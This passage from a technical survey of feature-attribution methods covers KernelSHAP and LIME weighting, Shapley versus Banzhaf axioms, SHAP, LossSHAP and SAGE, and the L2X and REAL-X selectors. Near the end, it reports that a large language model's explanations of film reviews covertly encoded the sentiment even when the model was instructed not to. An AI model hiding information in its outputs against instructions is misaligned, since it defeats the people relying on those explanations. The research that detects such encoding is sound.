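$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

For the empty and full sets, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore match $v$ exactly on those two sets, which fixes $b_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and makes the other coefficients sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$.

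To find how the fit divides that total, move a little credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$. This affects only the subsets that contain one of the two but not both. Let $T$ be any subset without either, and pair $T \cup \{i\}$ with $T \cup \{j\}$, which have the same size and so the same weight. The other coefficients cancel within each pair, and at the minimum

$$b_i - b_j = \frac{\sum_T \pi(T \cup \{i\})\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T \pi(T \cup \{i\})}.$$

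Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives an average of the same differences, in which each size of $T$ has equal total weight. There are $\binom{d-2}{|T|}$ subsets $T$ of a given size, so $\pi(S)$ must be proportional to $1/\binom{d-2}{|S|-1}$. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) writes the weights in this simpler form, which is $d$ times Lundberg and Lee's. The coefficients now have the same pairwise differences and the same total as the Shapley values, so each coefficient equals the Shapley value of its feature.

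With ten features, a subset of one or nine features counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. With three features, all the finite weights are equal, so the Shapley fit differs from the Banzhaf fit only because it must match the model's outputs with no features and with all three. For the any-of-three model, the Banzhaf fit is $0.5 + 0.25\,|S|$. It predicts 0.5 with no features and 1.25 with all three, where the true values are 0 and 1.

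### Where LIME and KernelSHAP part

KernelSHAP solves this problem with the Shapley weights and no penalty. Software can enforce the infinite weights as constraints or replace them with a large number, such as the $10^6$ that *shapr* (2025) suggests. LIME differs from KernelSHAP in its subset weights and its limit on the number of features. For tables, it also replaces values differently.

The default weights in LIME's software, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write them, are

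$$\pi(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{|S|/d}\,\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma^2$ equal to 0.25 for images, 25 for text and $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for tables. The weight is 1 for the full set and falls as features disappear. For images it falls to 0.018 at the empty set, exactly where KernelSHAP's weight is infinite.

This strongly affects the any-of-three model, whose output is 0 only when all three features are off. An unpenalised fit to all eight subsets gives each feature 0.245 with the text weights, close to the Banzhaf value, but only 0.014 with the image weights. Adding a fourth feature that the model ignores raises the first three to 0.11 with the image weights and gives the ignored feature −0.03. This happens because the three useful features are now all off in a subset that contains only the ignored feature, and that subset has a weight of 0.37.

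Such a small game exaggerates the effect. With many features, most subsets contain about half of them and have similar weights. Lin and colleagues computed the unpenalised fit for 10 to 25 features and found it almost identical to the Banzhaf value at all three default settings. With a very small $\sigma^2$, the fit approached remove-one.

Their calculation counts each subset once. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that first draws the number of features to keep, so very small and very large subsets are drawn more often than they would be if all subsets were equally likely. A subset's effective weight is therefore its probability of being drawn multiplied by $\pi(S)$. In the any-of-three model with a flat $\pi$, making the sizes 0 to 3 equally likely raises each score from 0.25 to 0.30.

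LIME also limits an explanation to $K$ features. It selects them with the Lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary weighted least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can make sense of hundreds of weights. In one of their examples, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate, but a short list of words showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. Because of the limit, equally useful features may get different scores. With $K = 1$ and equal subset weights, one of the three interchangeable features would get 1/4 and the other two 0.

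For tabular data, the game differs too. By default, LIME divides each continuous feature's values into four bins with equal shares of the data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value from that bin, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a feature counts as present if its bin matches that of the input. A "present" feature therefore usually has a different value from the one in the input, and each feature is present in only a quarter of the samples.

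Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and outputs that feature's value. For an input of 60, LIME compares the average output in the input's bin (50 to 75), which is 62.5, with the average in the other three bins, which is about 45.8. Its score is the difference, about 16.7, and would be the same for an input of 51 or 74. KernelSHAP subtracts the overall average of 50 from the output, so it gives 10 for an input of 60, 1 for 51 and 24 for 74. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that binning makes LIME's samples resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, which the proximity weights partly offset.

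Comparing LIME with KernelSHAP on tabular data changes both the removal rule and the summary. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's exponential weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects quite differently. Lundberg and Lee also found large differences on two decision trees, but they ran LIME's released software, so the weights may not be the only cause.

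### What the axioms require

The four properties in Shapley's theorem also separate the other summaries.

| Summary | Scores sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ | Features with equal contributions score equally | A feature that never changes the value scores 0 | Scores of a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Include-one | no | yes | yes | yes |
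| Mean-when-included | no | yes | no | yes |
| Banzhaf value | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME with a limit of $K$ features | no | not always | not always | no |

Game theorists call these properties efficiency, symmetry, null (or dummy) and linearity. Gevaert and Saeys give a short proof of the theorem. It starts with a game that is worth 1 when all $t$ members of a group are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group never change the value, so they get 0. The members have identical roles, so their scores are equal, and since the scores sum to 1, each gets $1/t$. Every game that is worth 0 when no features are present is a weighted sum of games like this one, so linearity fixes its scores. Any other game differs from one of these only by a constant, which doesn't change the marginal contributions.

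The Banzhaf value follows from a different rule about totals, 2-efficiency, which requires that if two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of their old scores. Merging two members of the group leaves a group of $t - 1$, so each member of the smaller group must score twice as much as each member of the original group. Since the member of a group of one scores 1, each member of a group of $t$ scores $1/2^{t-1}$.

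This difference matters when deciding what counts as a feature, for example whether to treat a long word as one feature or as two tokens. Merging features 2 and 3 of the any-of-three model leaves an any-of-two model, in which the merged feature scores 1/2 under both rules. The separate Banzhaf values of features 2 and 3 also add up to 1/2 (1/4 + 1/4), but their Shapley values add up to 2/3 (1/3 + 1/3).

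### Are the axioms binding for explanations?

Lundberg and Lee argue that an explanation should meet three conditions. It must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), and it must give missing features no credit. It must also be consistent, so if a model changes and a feature now contributes at least as much to every subset as before, that feature's score must not fall. They say that only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME must break at least one.

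Their theorem also needs symmetry as a separate condition, although they call it redundant. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes to the output also satisfies their three conditions. For the any-of-three model, this gives 1, 0 and 0, which sum to the output. The asymmetric Shapley values described earlier deliberately drop symmetry to use knowledge about causes.

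Lundberg and Lee also tested the axioms against human judgement. In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with only one symptom, 2 with both and 0 with neither. In another, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the profit depended only on the best result. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

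Neither study supports Shapley values over Banzhaf values. For a patient with both symptoms, both rules give the fever and the cough 1 each. For the profit, both give \$3, \$2 and \$0, because the third man adds nothing, which leaves only two active players. The studies also asked people to share out the whole amount, so their answers had to have the summing property.

Efficiency is the main property in dispute. It is essential for dividing a company's profit, but explaining a prediction involves no payments. Covert and colleagues concede that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use. They still regard the Shapley value as the most complete summary, because it accounts for interactions that remove-one and include-one miss and because its scores are shares of a known total. A Shapley value of 0.2 out of a total of 0.8 is a quarter of the change in the prediction.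 A Banzhaf value of 0.2 is an average effect, and Banzhaf values may sum to much more or less than the change being explained.

Another criticism is that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other, as marginal and conditional SHAP do. Gevaert and Saeys take this criticism from earlier work and respond by stating requirements for the model itself, then working out which combinations of removal rule and summary meet them.

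Lin and colleagues compare the rules by how much errors in the game's values can change the scores. They bound the Euclidean distance between the original and changed scores by a constant times the Euclidean distance between the original and changed values. For ten features, the constant is about 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3 for remove-one. The Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of any symmetric rule whose scores always lie between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. If the scores must also sum to the total, the Shapley value has the smallest. But their bound is the same for all three rules when they instead limit the largest error in any single value of the game.

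## Explaining a prediction or its error: SHAP, LossSHAP and SAGE

SHAP, LossSHAP, SAGE and Shapley Effects are all defined using conditional removal and Shapley values, but they explain different model behaviours. SHAP explains a prediction, LossSHAP the error on one example, SAGE the error over a dataset, and Shapley Effects the variation in the model's output.

### The four games

Covert and colleagues give these games, with $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, $y$ for the true answer and $\ell$ for the measure of error:

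| Method | Game | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | $F(x_S)$ | no |
| LossSHAP | $-\ell(F(x_S), y)$ | yes |
| SAGE | $-\mathbb{E}_{XY}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$ | yes |
| Shapley Effects | $-\mathbb{E}_X[\ell(F(X_S), f(X))]$ | no |

Shapley Effects come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a function's inputs affects its output. Their error measure is the squared difference, and

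$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - F(X_S))^2\bigr] = \text{Var}(f(X)) - \text{Var}(F(X_S)).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every subset, so the scores depend only on $\text{Var}(F(X_S))$, the part of the output's variance that the known features account for. Adding a feature never reduces this part, so no score is negative. Dividing the scores by the total variance makes them sum to one, so *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) interprets them as percentages.

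### Opposite signs for the same feature

Suppose a model predicts from a single test whether a patient has a disease. It outputs a probability of 0.5 without the test result and 0.9 with a positive result. If a healthy patient tests positive, SHAP gives the test a score of +0.4, the difference between the two probabilities.

For LossSHAP, take the log loss, a common error measure for classifiers. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The model gave "healthy" a probability of 0.5 without the test and 0.1 with it, so the LossSHAP score is

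$$\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -1.61.$$

Both scores are correct, because the test raised the predicted probability, which made the prediction worse. For a patient with the same result who does have the disease, SHAP still gives +0.4, but LossSHAP gives $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5 \approx +0.59$. The sizes of +0.4 and −1.61 can't be compared, because the first is a change in probability and the second is a change in log loss.

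Some charts also leave out the minus sign in the LossSHAP game. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) plots each feature's effect on the error itself, so a positive value there means the feature increased the error.

### SAGE as an average of LossSHAP

The SAGE game is the LossSHAP game averaged over the data. Shapley values are linear, so the scores of an averaged game are the averages of the separate scores:

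$$\phi_i(v_{\text{SAGE}}) = \mathbb{E}_{XY}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{\text{LossSHAP}, X, Y})\bigr]$$

If nine in ten patients who test positive have the disease, the test's LossSHAP score is +0.59 for those who have it and −1.61 for those who don't. The average score across all patients who test positive is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about +0.37, so a useful feature can still have a large negative score for some patients.

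Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE and derived this relationship in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They also found that computing SAGE by explaining every example separately took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as their own method, which samples examples and feature orders together.

Under conditional removal, each feature's ordinary SHAP values average to zero over the data, because the average of $F(X_S)$ is the model's mean output for every subset $S$. Summary charts therefore usually average the absolute SHAP values, which measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

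### A strong influence that does not reduce the error

The medical test can also show how far influence and usefulness can part. Suppose half of all patients test positive, and the model outputs 0.9 for them and 0.1 for the others. The test moves every prediction by 0.4, and its Shapley Effects score is the variance of the output, 0.4² = 0.16. Neither number depends on whether the test is any good, but SAGE does:

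| How often the test is right | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley Effects | SAGE, squared error | SAGE, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.51 |

In the last row, the test is no more accurate than a coin toss, and the model would predict better without it. In the middle row, 70% of the test results are correct. Compared with predicting 0.5, each correct result lowers the squared error by 0.24 and each wrong one raises it by 0.56, so using the test leaves the average error unchanged.

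The test in the middle row is informative, but the model relies on it too heavily. A model that output 0.7 and 0.3 would get a SAGE value of 0.04 from the same test. A SAGE value of zero therefore means that a particular model gains nothing from the feature under a particular error measure. In the middle row, the test still raises the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 70%.

In the first row, SAGE with squared error equals Shapley Effects. Covert and colleagues prove that the two agree whenever the model's output is the true expected value of $Y$ given the features, which here means that a prediction of 0.9 comes true 90% of the time.

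Papers do not always use the names this way. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses "conditional SAGE" for a game that compares $F(X_S)$ with the model's own output $f(X)$, which is Shapley Effects under the definitions above. A reader can tell the two apart by the true answers $Y$, which appear only in SAGE's formula.

### Probability or log-odds

Even when two output scales rank the features in the same order, they can disagree about how much more one matters than another. Take a model whose log-odds start at 0, with one feature that adds 4 and another that adds 2. On the log-odds scale, the Shapley values are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2 to 1. Converting the log-odds of each subset gives probabilities of 0.500 with no features, 0.982 with the first, 0.881 with the second and 0.998 with both. The marginal contributions are then:

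| Feature | Joins first | Joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 4 to the log-odds | 0.482 | 0.117 | 0.30 |
| adds 2 to the log-odds | 0.381 | 0.016 | 0.20 |

The ratio falls to about 3 to 2 because the probability saturates. It cannot exceed 1, and either feature alone takes it most of the way there, so the feature added second can raise it only a little, however strong its evidence. Log-odds have no upper limit, so on that scale each feature adds the same amount whether it comes first or second.

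To illustrate the problem, Delaunay uses a hospital triage note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds would take a probability of 0.85 to 0.5. Delaunay therefore runs KernelSHAP on log-odds, and notes that studies of language models have almost always used raw probabilities.

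With conditional removal, the order of averaging and converting between log-odds and probabilities also matters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on the unknown features. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, is 0.74. Two programs that both report scores in log-odds can therefore compute Shapley values for different games, if one averages log-odds and the other averages probabilities before converting.

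The choice of scale can determine whether a feature gets a nonzero score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies logistic and similar models with two independent, normally distributed features. For a person with exactly average values of both features, each feature scores zero in log-odds. If that person's log-odds are above zero, both features score above zero in probability. When a feature is unknown, its possible values raise and lower the log-odds equally, but the decreases change the probability more because the probability curve flattens towards 1. This lowers the expected probability, and learning that the feature is average removes that reduction.

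Kumar and Chandran also explain the yes-or-no decision that a bank might base on the same model. That output jumps at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side can get very different scores. They find that explanations of the three outputs can disagree about a feature's sign and about which feature matters most. A bank estimating its default rate has reason to explain the probability, while a refused applicant wants the decision explained.

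### Finding faults in a hospital's model

LossSHAP is mainly used for debugging. Lundberg and colleagues tested it on records of 147,000 procedures, with 2,185 features, from two hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They trained a tree ensemble on the first year to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room. They then ran the model on the following three years to simulate deployment, and tracked each feature's contribution to the squared error.

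Two-thirds of the way through the data, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms. It was clear in the LossSHAP plot for room 6, where the feature switched from lowering the error to raising it.

That test was easy in one respect, because Lundberg and colleagues knew which of the 2,185 features to look at. The plots also revealed two faults they had not planted, which are better evidence. A spike in the plot for general anaesthesia led them to a broken link in one hospital's record system, which had left the anaesthesia type blank for a group of procedures. Another plot showed that a feature marking atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, had slowly gone from reducing the model's error to increasing it. New catheters and changes in staffing had made the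 procedure faster, but the model still predicted the old durations.

SHAP values for the predictions would not have shown the cause of this second fault, because the model treated the heart procedure the same way throughout and only the true durations changed.

In the experiment, Lundberg and colleagues departed from the theoretical definition by using marginal removal with 200 reference examples, because path-dependent TreeSHAP cannot explain a non-linear function of the output such as the error. Covert and colleagues also used marginal removal in their SAGE experiments. In one, they corrupted a bank's marketing data by shifting the month of each call by one or recording call durations in the wrong unit. The SAGE value of the corrupted feature changed visibly, which pointed to the source of the model's extra errors.

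### Audits and scientific discovery

An auditor who wants to know why a model refused someone a loan needs an explanation of the prediction. LossSHAP can't be used here because it requires the true outcome, and nobody knows whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. Shapley Effects or mean absolute SHAP values are better than SAGE for measuring how much the model relies on a feature across all applicants. As the table above shows, a feature can change every prediction and still have a SAGE value of zero, so an auditor using only SAGE could overlook a sensitive feature that greatly affects people's chances of getting a loan.

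Scientists usually want to learn about the outcome itself, such as which genes carry information about a disease. SAGE has a precise meaning for this purpose when the model outputs the true probability of each outcome and the loss is log loss. A feature's SAGE value is then a weighted average of how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome, taken over all sets of features one might already know, and it is never negative.

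Real models fall short of this ideal. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, under squared error, SAGE approaches the importance of the features in the population if the model approaches the best possible one. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) splits the error of a SAGE estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part caused by the model's own excess error, which more careful explanation does not remove. In the medical example, this second part is the gap between the overconfident model's value of 0 and the ideal model's 0.04. The paper therefore favours combining several models before measuring importance, rather than averaging the explanations of separate models.

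SAGE also gives credit to features the model doesn't use, because it removes features conditionally. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), most features get some importance, and the list can be too long to be useful. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers a marginal version of SAGE, but that version loses the link to information about the outcome, and that link was the reason to prefer SAGE for science.

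Some researchers explain two behaviours in the same study, the model's predictions and its predictive performance. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which studies games where players contribute to a common fund, uses SHAP for the size and direction of each feature's effect on the predictions. It uses permutation importance for predictive performance, shuffling one feature's values and measuring how much the error grows. The two methods also use different summary techniques, so a difference between their results may not come from the choice of behaviour alone.

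Global Shapley scores, including SAGE, are not enough to decide which features to collect in future. Sarpong and Commey call this a separate decision and cite counterexamples in which Shapley values lead to a poor selection. If the medical dataset contained the 90% accurate test twice, SAGE with squared error would give each copy 0.08, half of the original 0.16. Removing one copy would not increase the error, but removing both would increase it by 0.16.

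## Training the surrogate model: L2X and REAL-X

L2X and REAL-X explain a prediction by showing a few of the input's features instead of scoring them all. Both choose features that are enough for a surrogate model to reproduce the original prediction. They make the same three design choices and differ mainly in how they train the surrogate. On some data, this difference causes one method to show the evidence for the prediction and the other to show meaningless pixels.

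### The shared aim

L2X and REAL-X each train two neural networks, a selector and a surrogate. The selector takes the whole input $x$ and selects a subset $S$ of the features. The surrogate predicts the output from only the values of the features in $S$. After training, explaining a new input takes one pass through the selector, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of the original model for each input.

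*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed L2X, a method for finding the features that share the most information with the model's output. For a classifier, these features make it possible to give high probability to the classes the original model favours. The ideal probability is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the chance of class $y$ given only the values shown. This probability is the output under conditional removal, and it is usually unknown, so the surrogate has to estimate it.

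### Two training procedures

Let $f_y(x)$ be the original model's probability for class $y$, and $g(y \mid \tilde{x}_S)$ the surrogate's probability when the features outside $S$ are hidden. L2X trains both networks to maximise a single objective:

$$\max_{g,\ \text{selector}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{selector}(x)} \Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x) \log g(y \mid \tilde{x}_S)\Bigr], \qquad |S| = k$$

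In each training step, the selector picks $k$ features, L2X sets the rest to zero, and it updates both networks to bring the surrogate's prediction closer to the original model's. An all-or-nothing choice of features provides no gradient to learn from, so during training L2X approximates it with a soft choice that can partly keep a feature.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proposed REAL-X, which gives each network its own objective. The surrogate learns from random subsets $R$, which keep each feature with probability one half whatever the input is:

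$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{R} \Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x) \log g(y \mid \tilde{x}_R)\Bigr]$$

The selector then looks for subsets that work well with this surrogate, at a cost of $\lambda$ per feature:

$$\max_{\text{selector}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{selector}(x)} \Bigl[\sum_y f_y(x) \log g(y \mid \tilde{x}_S) - \lambda |S|\Bigr]$$

The simplest way to run REAL-X is to train the surrogate, freeze it, and then train the selector. The published algorithm updates both networks in the same loop, but the surrogate still never learns from the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well. They also used true labels in place of $f_y(x)$, so the method explains the data rather than the model.

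### A code made of noise

Suppose an input has four features. Features 1 and 2 are pure noise, with values such as 0.7 or −1.3. Features 3 and 4 are independent coin flips, coded as −1 or 1. The class is 1 if features 3 and 4 differ and 0 if they match. The original model always predicts the class correctly.

A selector could keep only feature 1 when the class is 0 and only feature 2 when the class is 1. A surrogate trained jointly with this selector learns to predict class 0 when it receives feature 1 and class 1 when it receives feature 2. Its predictions are always correct, even though the value it receives is unrelated to the class, because the selector has already classified the input and encoded the class in its choice of feature.

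A surrogate trained on random subsets has seen feature 1 survive equally often in both classes. It gives each class a probability of one half and is right half the time. The two objectives, before any cost for features, are:

| Features kept | Surrogate trained with the selector | Surrogate trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for class 0, 2 for class 1 | 0 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |
| 3 and 4 for both classes | 0 | 0 |

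If L2X may show one feature, the code reaches zero, the highest possible value, while no honest choice of a single feature does better than −0.69. With a penalty per feature instead of a fixed number of features, the code still scores higher under joint training, because it uses one feature and the honest explanation uses two. The failure therefore does not come from L2X's fixed subset size. REAL-X's selector selects features 3 and 4 if their combined penalty is less than 0.69, and otherwise shows nothing.

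The difference comes down to what a perfectly trained surrogate would output:

$$\text{L2X: } p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) \qquad\qquad \text{REAL-X: } p(y \mid x_S)$$

REAL-X's surrogate must predict from the values of the selected features, because features selected at random give no information about the input through the selection itself. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X's objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of a model that combines the selector and surrogate. A high value means that the two predict well together, which they can do without using the values of the selected features.

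Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal solution under joint training with a penalty per feature selects at most one feature for each input. There are 785 ways to select at most one pixel from a 784-pixel image, far more than the ten needed to identify a digit. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two, enough to also encode small differences in uncertainty.

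Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a heart scan best predicts a patient's risk of dying if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more predictive if troponin is normal. If the selector gives the surrogate the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, its choice already reveals the troponin result, so it can leave troponin out.

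### From digits to chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X and INVASE, an earlier method that trains its two networks together but, like REAL-X, penalises each selected feature. Covert and colleagues place INVASE under a different removal rule from L2X and REAL-X because its second network is a predictor trained with missing inputs. Since INVASE and REAL-X also use different optimisers, Jethani and colleagues built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's penalty and optimiser but trains the networks together.

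The REAL-X experiments used simulated data with eleven features, where the value of one feature controlled which group of the others determined the label. They also used the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The procedure for checking the explanations, called EVAL-X, trains a separate surrogate on random subsets of the features and measures how well it predicts the label from the features an explanation selects.

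| Method | Training | Deciding feature shown, in three simulated datasets | Digits: accuracy of the method's own surrogate | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | joint | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | joint | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | joint | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | random subsets | 100%, 100%, 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% |

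L2X reached 96% accuracy by selecting a single pixel per digit image. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X was barely more accurate than guessing among the ten digits. The penalty per feature and the optimiser do not prevent this failure, since BASE-X has both and still loses much of its accuracy under EVAL-X.

The same happened with 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own surrogate classified 75% of the test images correctly, but EVAL-X classified only 54% correctly from the same selections. INVASE and BASE-X did slightly worse under EVAL-X, and REAL-X did better than all three. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the regions shown were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

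EVAL-X favours REAL-X because it is trained in exactly the same way as REAL-X's own surrogate. The radiologists' rankings and the simulated data do not have this bias. On the simulated data, however, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

These results do not mean that L2X always produces a code. In the original tests, Chen, Song and colleagues used it to pick ten words from each film review and gave only those words to the classifier being explained. The classifier assigned the same label as it did to the full review in 90.8% of cases. It had been trained without the selector, so it could not have learned a code, and the words must have carried much of the sentiment. People who saw only the ten words also agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, excluding reviews whose words seemed neutral.

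### Codes that survive random training

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem for any method that shows a subset. An explanation is encoding if, for some of the subsets and values it shows, the fact that it chose this subset gives further information about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the explanation chose } S) \neq p(y \mid x_S)$$

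By this definition, training the surrogate on random subsets does not fully solve the problem. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with 90% probability if $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with 90% probability if $c$ is 0. An explanation that shows only the coin selected by $c$ hides $c$ itself.

EVAL-X gives the shown value a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 when this coin is the one being copied and 0.5 when it is not. Since the label actually matches the shown coin 90% of the time, the explanation's average score is

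$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44.$$

Always showing $c$ doesn't encode anything, but it scores only −0.69. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanations with the best possible EVAL-X score never encode. But when explanations may show only a limited number of features, an encoding one can score highest.

REAL-X's selector maximises the same kind of score, so it can fail here too. With a penalty of 0.2 per feature, showing only the copied coin gives −0.44 − 0.2 = −0.64, showing $c$ as well gives −0.33 − 0.4 = −0.73, and showing nothing gives −0.69. The best selector therefore hides $c$. With a penalty of 0.05, it would show both coins. This is consistent with the perfect scores on the simulated data, where Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1.

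In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which accounts for how much the choice of subset reveals about the label beyond what the values shown reveal. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They also apply the score to explanations that a large language model wrote for film reviews, and find that these encode the sentiment even when the model is instructed to avoid this.

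A selection can leak the answer even without a selector network. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that SHAP, LIME and many other methods score features for one class, so keeping only the top-scoring features removes the evidence against that class. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on the full discharge note. The note says the patient "denies chest pain", and dropping "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

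If features are scored for the true label, the selected features can predict it better than the full input does. Scoring them for the model's predicted class removes that advantage on average, but the selected features can still make that class look too certain for some patients. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath therefore propose SHAP-KL, which scores features by how closely they preserve the probabilities of all the classes.

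### Joint training without a visible gap

In the noise example, the surrogate gets the code from which feature is zero. If random noise replaced the hidden feature instead, both features would have ordinary noise values, and the surrogate could not determine which one the selector had kept. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses this idea to train both networks together. It mixes each feature with a random value drawn from that feature's own distribution, and the selector controls the proportions.

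They prove that no information leaks if each feature is either kept or fully replaced, with replacements drawn from the conditional distribution. The method they tested only approximates this, because it mixes features partially and draws each replacement separately, as QII does. A surrogate could therefore, in principle, detect combinations that never occur in real data.

In a typical run of simulations like those of Jethani and colleagues, Hide&Seek and REAL-X identified the deciding feature in all cases, INVASE in about 51% and L2X in about 58%. The theory predicts a rate near 50% for a jointly trained pair, because a zero can stand for one of the deciding feature's two settings, so the feature needs to be shown only when it has the other setting. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only this error by hand, the share of relevant features that INVASE found rose from 83–90% to more than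 99%.

Training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000 took L2X 3 seconds, Hide&Seek 5 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes.

REAL-X's surrogate has a harder task than the others because it must predict well from every possible subset of features, not only those the selector uses. Ellinson and colleagues also simulated labels for real credit-card records with strongly correlated features. In the three settings with a deciding feature, REAL-X found 63%, 79% and 48% of the relevant features, compared with 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE and 87%, 96% and 87% for Hide&Seek. A method that avoids codes can therefore still miss relevant features if its surrogate predicts poorly.

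### Four ways to get a value for every subset

Conditional SHAP uses the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$, which is the best prediction of $f(X)$ from $x_S$ under squared error. One can therefore estimate it by training a model to predict the original model's output from some of the features.

The most direct way is to train a separate model for each subset of features to predict the output of $f$. With 14 features, this takes 16,382 models, not counting the empty and full sets, whose values need no training. Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM also use separate models, but train them to predict the true label, so their scores measure how useful the features are for learning the task rather than how one trained model uses them.

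A single surrogate can cover all subsets if it receives the known values and a list of which features are known. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) trains such a surrogate for image classifiers and uses its outputs as the game. In theory, how often each subset appears in training doesn't matter as long as every subset can appear, because the error is a sum with one term per subset and a sufficiently flexible model can minimise each term separately. But the subsets must be drawn independently of the input, and L2X breaks this condition.

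In practice, it matters how often each subset of pixels appears in training. If coin flips decide which of an image's 784 pixels to keep, nearly every training image keeps between 350 and 434 of them. A surrogate trained this way has to extrapolate to images with a single pixel, so the exact EVAL-X accuracy of 11.4% for L2X's digits is uncertain. Still, no model could get near 96% from one pixel unless the choice of pixel revealed the digit.

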